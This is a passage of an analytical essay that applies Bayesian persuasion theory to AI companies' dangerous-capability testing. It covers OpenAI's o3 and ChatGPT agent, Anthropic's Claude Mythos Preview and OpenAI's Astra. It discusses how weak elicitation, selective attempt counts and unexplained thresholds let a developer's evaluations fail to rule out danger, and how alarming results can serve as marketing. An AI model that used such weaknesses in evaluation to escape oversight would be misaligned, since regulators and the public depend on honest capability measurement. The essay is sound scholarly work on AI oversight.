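Whether silence counts as bad news depends partly on what the decision-maker would do without evidence. In the simplest version of Perez-Richet's model, the sender either reveals the truth or reveals nothing. If the decision-maker would refuse by default, the only equilibrium is full revelation, because deserving senders come forward and she knows that the rest are undeserving. If she would approve by default, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone reveals because silence would alarm her, and one in which everyone stays silent and she approves them all.

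So silence is informative when a model is presumed dangerous, but the decision-maker would refuse such a model anyway. When a model is presumed safe, whether silence is informative depends on what people expect. Suppose only one developer in ten is worried, so the average risk is 4.8%. If nobody tests, she approves every model and gets 0.52 on average. If everyone expects her to assume that an untested model comes from a worried developer, all developers test at 74% and she gets 0.84. She can't easily get developers to switch from not testing to testing, because while nearly everyone is silent, an untested model has only a 4.8% risk.

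Even when a developer's silence suggests that it is worried, its audience doesn't assume the worst. In the sales example, customers put the chance that a model is dangerous at 30% if the developer doesn't test it, and at 100% if a test flags it. Hedlund contrasts this with Paul Milgrom's classic result, in which a receiver always assumes the worst about withheld information.

Some developers are silent for innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff or secure facilities. Suppose that 375 developers in 1,000 with models like A can't run a perfect test. The other 625 can, and they publish the result if it is good. The 600 with harmless models publish. The 25 with dangerous models stay silent, as do the 375 who can't test, 15 of whom have dangerous models without knowing it. That makes 40 dangerous models among 400 silent developers, exactly 10%, so the decision-maker releases them all. If fewer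 developers were unable to test, she would refuse every silent one.

Model B's developers can't hide in this way, because those who couldn't test are at 40% and those who hid a flag are at 100%, so any mixture of the two is far above the threshold. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) gives a general version for a sender whose preferred action doesn't depend on the truth. He can sometimes do as well as if he had publicly committed to his test, even though he may have been unable to run one. This requires that silence lead the receiver to the action he likes least, which she will choose only if the chance that he had no test to run is low enough.

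The audience may also fail to infer bad news from missing information. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, review evidence that sellers often don't reveal as much as the theory predicts. Makers of healthy food tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily and makers of unhealthy food often don't. Yet compulsory labels shift demand, so shoppers had evidently not worked out that unlabelled food was probably less healthy.

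In their own experiment, participants could delegate three kinds of task to a pool of AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about quality, participants used the systems too little when poor ones were rare and too much when poor ones were common, and learned only slowly. The experimenters decided what to hide, so the results don't show how people interpret a company's silence. They do suggest ordinary users are bad at forming the beliefs that the theory assumes. A regulator with expert staff should do better, but investors and customers may not.

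A rule can replace the inference. Alonso and Câmara mention that in some paternity cases a man who refuses a DNA test automatically becomes the legal father. The equivalent for AI would be to treat any untested model as dangerous. Among the 1,000 models like A, this rule would stop the 40 dangerous models and 360 harmless ones whose developers couldn't test. At a threshold of 10%, the loss from stopping the harmless models exactly cancels the gain from stopping the dangerous ones, so the rule would help the decision-maker only if it led some of the 375 to find a way to test.

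## How the predictions compare with what developers do

The predictions depend on what people believe before a test, how much doubt they accept at release, and what a developer gains or loses from a flag. Companies don't publish numbers for any of these, so the entries below are guesses based on what they wrote about their models. Another reader could reasonably put some of the models on the other side of the threshold.

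| Case | Likely prior | Likely threshold | Likely premium for danger | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tests of OpenAI's o3, 2025 | Just under the threshold | Unclear | Little or none | Tests whose flags cannot change the decision |
| Biology tests of ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Near the threshold or above it | Low | Little or none, but safeguards lose few sales | Safeguards, without a test strong enough to rule out danger |
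| Cyber tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Above the threshold | Low for general release, higher for selected users | Large | A thorough search for dangerous abilities and prominent reporting of what it finds |
| Cyber tests of OpenAI's Astra, August and September 2026 | Above the threshold | Low for general release, higher for selected users | Large | The same as for Mythos |

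### High scores, released anyway

Much of the evidence that developers run weak tests comes from AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 critique of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It mainly criticizes the companies for publishing scores and a verdict without explaining how the scores support the verdict. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but it judged the reasoning model o3 to be still below that level and released it. Of the four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI reported, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three, and did so well on the other that OpenAI thought the test was reaching saturation.

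Suppose "on the cusp" means a 9% prior probability that the model is dangerous, and the developer blocks release above 10%. A flag then blocks release if a dangerous model is more than about 1.12 times as likely as a harmless one to produce it. So o3's scores could leave the decision unchanged only if OpenAI thought harmless models would get such scores almost as often as dangerous ones. That may be true of a question set that most recent models beat. But high scores at best leave the probability of danger unchanged, so OpenAI's confidence in o3 must have come from something other than these results.

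The other two companies left similar gaps. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous biological or chemical capabilities, and shared results from six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests it based its decision on. In a report on an earlier model, Anthropic had said that one biology benchmark was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. According to AI Lab Watch, it did not repeat this in the Claude 4 report.

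OpenAI's cyber reports had the same problem. OpenAI said its models were below the dangerous level partly because they did not succeed often enough at professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker must break into a system to find a hidden string. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, but OpenAI did not say what rate would have been enough. A decision-maker who doesn't know how often a dangerous model would score 70%, and how often a harmless one would, cannot calculate the posterior probability that the model is dangerous. Such a report is closer to the unverifiable claims that Farrell and Gibbons studied than to a test in the persuasion model.

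The critique also gives examples of poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent evaluation group, had already measured 0.51 for the older model. Anthropic has said that its scores are not directly comparable with METR's, but the critic still wants it to explain the gap. Another example is Meta's cyber tests, apparently the ones that Project Naptime repeated with better tools. Meta correctly concluded that its model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, but the tests could not support that conclusion.

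The rules for counting attempts matter as much as tools. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A model that succeeds at a task 15% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries. Anthropic once planned to allow ten tries per task because it thought a 10% success rate could probably be raised easily, but it later reported single attempts.

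All this fits the prediction that the developer of a model presumed safe will be indifferent among tests that can't block release and, if tests cost money, will pick the cheapest. It would fit just as well if the company was merely in a hurry. DeepMind's recalculation is slight evidence against a strategic motive because it made the company's own model look much more capable, but that evidence is even weaker if the higher score was never going to affect release.

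Reporting improved in some respects soon afterwards. In July 2025 OpenAI tested a version of ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code, that had been trained not to refuse. It counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts. The biology section of its report gave experts' scores for comparison but didn't state what score would have changed OpenAI's decision. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a reporting standard, and still found areas where companies disclosed little.

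Outside assessments don't yet fill the gap. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and put the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do an audit at either of the top two levels.

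### Safeguards in place of proof

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which its policy requires safeguards. It defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but was taking a precautionary approach. It reasoned that each recent model had improved only slightly on the last, but that several slight improvements could together bring a model to the High threshold.

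The model predicts this choice when safeguards are cheap, because even the best test can save the developer no more than the cost of the safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million, or 2% of the value of a $500 million release. If the initial probability that the AI has the dangerous capability is 40%, and it can be released without safeguards only if testing lowers that probability to 10%, the best test is worth about $6.7 million to the developer. A test that can't lower the probability that far is worth nothing.

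OpenAI ran many tests, but most of them could not have settled the question. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, every model it tested beat the average human score of 40%, including GPT-4o, a much older model. On questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, all the models beat a strong PhD-level expert, but none reached the experts' consensus score. Seven invited specialists each spent three to five hours with the model. They thought it could help graduate students a great deal, but said that a novice would still need practical skills and that the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

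ChatGPT agent did slightly better than o3 on some of these tests and about the same on others, yet OpenAI had classified o3 below High. The classification therefore changed much more than the evidence did. OpenAI says the prior had been rising all along. The company may also have become less willing to accept doubt. Under the persuasion model, a third possible explanation is that OpenAI's safeguards were now ready and placed little burden on it.

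Reactions to the decision differed. NTI's *Risky Business* lists classifying a system as High without definitive evidence among several best practices that other developers could copy. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections. The critic behind AI Lab Watch was less satisfied, noting in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls that High also requires, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim.

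OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in 2025, saying that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities. It kept the smaller Sonnet 4 below the threshold, partly on the grounds that Sonnet was less capable than Opus. As AI Lab Watch objected, being less capable than Opus doesn't show that Sonnet lacks the capability.

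The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to a better biology test that might have replaced the precaution. Nine novices completed its core tasks, four of them with the models' help. If the models made no difference, about half of the finishers should have had help, and a result of four out of nine would occur about 25% of the time. If the models were dangerous, in the sense of doubling a novice's chance of success, about two-thirds of the finishers should have had help, and the same result would occur about 10% of the time.

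The result is therefore roughly two and a half times as likely if the models were harmless as if they were dangerous. It lowers a 40% prior probability of danger to about 20%, still well above a 10% threshold. A trial twice the size with the same split would lower it to around 10%. But if "dangerous" means tripling a novice's chance of success, the actual trial lowers the probability to about 9%, and the decision-maker would allow release. So whether the most expensive kind of biology test can clear a model depends on how much help counts as "meaningful", which OpenAI's definition leaves open.

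A developer that cared only about releasing its model and one that cared only about safety might both have chosen safeguards for ChatGPT agent, because no available test would have shown in time whether the model had dangerous capabilities. They should differ in how hard they test the safeguards, since only the developer that cares about safety still has a reason to test them once the decision-maker trusts them. OpenAI had people attack the model's biological safeguards before release, which is some evidence that it cared about safety.

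In cybersecurity, OpenAI at first could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities, and within weeks it concluded that Astra did. One would expect this if a successful attack in a realistic test is conclusive while a laboratory trial is noisy. It doesn't show that OpenAI wanted its tests to flag Astra, although the company could sell a restricted version of a model it had declared dangerous.

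### Fear as marketing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available because of a large increase in its capabilities. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes this statement in a critical essay. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It gave a small group of organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their systems first.

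This looks like the case in which a developer profits more from a flag than from releasing a harmless model. Direct income from restricted access may have been small, since Anthropic helped to fund the consortium. The larger gain would come from investors and future customers. In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the columnist Parmy Olson ties the announcement to Anthropic's hopes for a successful share listing. She recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, then released it. She saw no resulting harm, only more intrigue about the company. By September 2026, Mint's *AI doomsaying* was making the same charge about the whole industry and its coming share sales.

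OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. He compared the marketing to building a bomb, threatening to drop it, and offering to sell a shelter for $100 million to customers the bomber chooses, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, which relays remarks reported by Business Insider. Altman runs a direct competitor, so his remark is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. He also acknowledged that some models would be dangerous enough to need a different kind of release, and OpenAI released Astra in a different way five months later.

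The more useful criticisms concern the evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, complained that Anthropic had published no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rates. She also said, as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, that withholding the model kept experts from checking the claims. Henry Ajder, also quoted there, thought the claims were substantial rather than theatre.

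Anthropic's headline figure for Claude Mythos was "thousands" of severe flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, the company extrapolated this from 198 reports that contractors reviewed by hand, giving the same severity rating as the model in about 90% of cases. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called that impressive but incomplete, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how often Mythos reported flaws that didn't exist. Similar models that find nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent ones in corrected code.

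The false alarms Schneier means are mistakes Mythos makes about software, whereas the false-alarm rate in the persuasion model is the chance that a test flags a harmless AI model. The two are connected because a weaker model could produce the same headline by reporting thousands of imaginary bugs. A test based on the raw count of reported bugs can therefore easily flag harmless models. A developer with a premium has a reason to choose this kind of test, which catches every dangerous model and some harmless ones.

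*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical post on the blog flyingpenguin, points out that the claim of "thousands" of unknown flaws appears in the launch post and the Glasswing announcement but not in the 244-page system card, whose cyber section runs to about seven pages and gives no count of such flaws. The theory would predict a loose test for the market and a careful one for the regulator. That reading is hard to sustain here because anyone can open both the launch post and the system card. Anthropic can't have expected to keep regulators from seeing its launch post, though it may have expected most readers not to look further.

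Users with access to Mythos had mixed results. The model reported five flaws it labeled as confirmed to the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw* reports that the maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and the last an ordinary bug. Their leader, Daniel Stenberg, thought the hype about Mythos was mostly marketing. According to SecurityWeek, Mozilla found more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox with the model's help, but Mozilla said elite human researchers could have found them all.

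The strongest evidence on what Mythos could do came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body with no commercial stake in the model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that the model was a step up from earlier ones and solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* describes the model as unable to reliably attack hardened networks by itself.

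Mythos completed more than 85% of the institute's apprentice-level challenges, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 did about as well on these short tasks. Mythos differed from them on long chains of steps. Its three successes in ten attempts show that it could complete such an attack, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so they give little information about how reliable the attacks were.

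In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

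GPT-5.5 was already on general sale, which suggested to sceptics that releasing Mythos would not have been a disaster. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* partly supports this view, because the two models perform similarly on most cyber tasks. But those tasks measure general hacking or work with known bugs. Mythos was well ahead on tests of finding and exploiting new flaws, the ability Anthropic had advertised.

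So the warnings contained a good deal of truth and also helped Anthropic, which is consistent with the theory. In the persuasion model, a known motive does not discredit a result, because the decision-maker knows the test and can allow for its errors. Motives matter here because the public didn't know the test behind the headline figure. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits Anthropic with admirable restraint but suspects that the model is "probably not as bad as they say". He passes on a friend's view that nobody can tell real concern from marketing without government oversight. The British tests helped tell them apart, since their results did not depend on what Anthropic stood to gain. The institute needed Anthropic's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and a company that was bluffing would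 have had less reason to cooperate.

Sincere warnings can also sound like advertising for another reason. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data on future models months ahead. Developers and outsiders therefore start from different priors. Outsiders who know that a developer has seen more should move partway towards its view, unless they think it would issue the same warning whatever it had seen.

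Older cases justify some suspicion of developers' reports. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes an episode that OpenAI recounted in GPT-4's system card without mentioning the human prompts and interventions involved. The article points out that companies publish system cards voluntarily, although the cards look like compulsory safety labels. Leicht argues more generally that developers can promote alarming evaluation results through the access they give evaluators and through what they feature in system cards, and that people get used to ignoring the alarm if developers then release the models without any visible consequence.

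### Tests in the domain where the skill sells

If the premium drives testing, developers should run stronger tests for cyber skills than for biology and publicise the cyber results more, because far more customers will pay for cyber skills than for skill with pathogens.

OpenAI's July 2025 report on ChatGPT agent seems to go against this. It lists seven kinds of biology and chemistry evaluation, with two outside organisations and a panel of experts, but only two kinds of cyber evaluation. Biology probably got more attention because OpenAI thought its models were close to the High threshold in that area, whereas its cyber results were clearly below it. Testing effort therefore followed OpenAI's prior belief about the model's capabilities more than the premium. The persuasion model without a premium would predict this if the extra effort went into tests that could change the decision, but a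 conscientious safety team would do the same.

The cyber tests were stronger than the biology tests because they asked the model to carry out attacks and checked whether they had worked. Most of the biology evidence consisted of answers to questions and experts' opinions, and describing a laboratory procedure shows less than breaking into a network. OpenAI ran more than 100 hacking challenges 16 times each, at least 1,600 runs in total. It also built two simulated networks and ran the larger one 30 times in each of three versions: with no help, with hints, and with part of the solution. No model completed either network without part of the solution.

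Publicity changed a good deal in 2026, when Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, the institute's follow-up tests and OpenAI's statements on Astra were all about cyber. But biology flags were already public in 2025. OpenAI itself announced ChatGPT agent's High classification, and newspapers reported it, although the company could hardly hope to sell help with weapons. Perhaps it wanted a reputation for caution, like the praise it received from NTI. The model of buyers who pay for danger leaves out this possible benefit of being believed responsible.

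Cost explains the stronger cyber tests about as well as the premium does, because simulated attacks are cheap to repeat, unlike laboratory trials. It explains the publicity less well, because publicizing a result about a pathogen would cost no more than publicizing one about a software flaw.

The two explanations would predict different behaviour if biology tests became cheap. Developers that respond to cost would run many more of them, while developers that respond to the premium would still put more effort into cyber. Some areas of biology, such as drug design, also have buyers, and a company could try to impress them by publicising strong results there without mentioning weapons. Results on the World-Class Biology test, run by the biosecurity group SecureBio, could be used this way because the test measures advanced knowledge through harmless questions. ChatGPT agent correctly answered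 four of ten questions chosen because o3 usually got them wrong, against an average of 1.5 for o3. Ten questions are too few to show much, and OpenAI used the result as evidence about risk.

### Separating strategy from cost, haste and immature methods

Some of the evidence points clearly to haste. ChatGPT agent seems to have changed while SecureBio was testing it. Instead of searching and reasoning at length, the model began answering after one step of about 15 seconds, and its scores on two of the tests fell below those of o3. A developer that wanted to hide its model's abilities could do this deliberately, but it would be unlikely to let the evaluators describe the problem in the developer's own report. If outside evaluators repeated the tests a month after release, the results would show how much of the shortfall was due to time pressure. If the scores rose sharply, haste would be the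 likelier cause.

Weak tests could just as plausibly result from immature methods. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, José Orallo, who researches AI evaluation at Cambridge, said the field was "in disarray". The article is about tests of whether models deceive people, but the weaknesses are general. OpenAI warned that its method of calculating margins of error can make them too narrow when a test has few questions.

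If poor methods were the only problem, mistakes should favour the developer about as often as they hurt it. We can't check this with poor elicitation, because it always makes a model look less capable. Contamination, where a model finds the answers online, makes it look more capable. OpenAI had earlier published a score of 43% for o3 on questions about laboratory protocols, just above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI removed more contaminated results, o3's score fell, and every model was below the median expert. The correction removed an apparent flag, which would have suited a developer avoiding flags. But OpenAI published it in the same report that classified ChatGPT agent as High, so the correction did not gain it a release. DeepMind's change from 0.15 to 0.72 went in the other direction. A longer list of corrections, with their dates and the decisions that followed, would show whether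 companies look equally hard for both kinds of error.

A sharper comparison would look at how a company tests the same skill in the same model for marketing and for safety, since companies also publish coding and research scores to attract customers. If a company gave its model several attempts and good tools on a benchmark it advertised, but one attempt and poor tools on a similar danger test, neither cost nor immature methods would explain the difference. The RE-Bench case comes close, because METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same model, but it isn't conclusive, since METR specialises in such tests and Anthropic says the scores aren't comparable. Company staff could make the exact comparison from internal logs.

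Changes in policy would also help distinguish strategic developers from those held back by cost or method. If a regulator lowered her threshold while the price of tests stayed the same, a strategic developer whose model went from presumed safe to presumed dangerous would start to want a test with a high detection rate. A developer held back by cost or method would test much as before. The persuasion model also predicts that a developer loses interest in ruling out danger once it has adopted safeguards and can release without a test. This is easy to check in biology by counting the hours of expert testing in OpenAI's reports before and after July 2025. A fall would support the model, but it could also mean that the company had run out of useful tests.

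If a developer wrote down its test plan before training, including the number of attempts, the hours of elicitation and the score that would count as a flag, it could not later adjust the test to what it had seen of the model. If developers published such plans and their tests were still weak mainly for models close to the threshold, haste and immature methods would be poor explanations.
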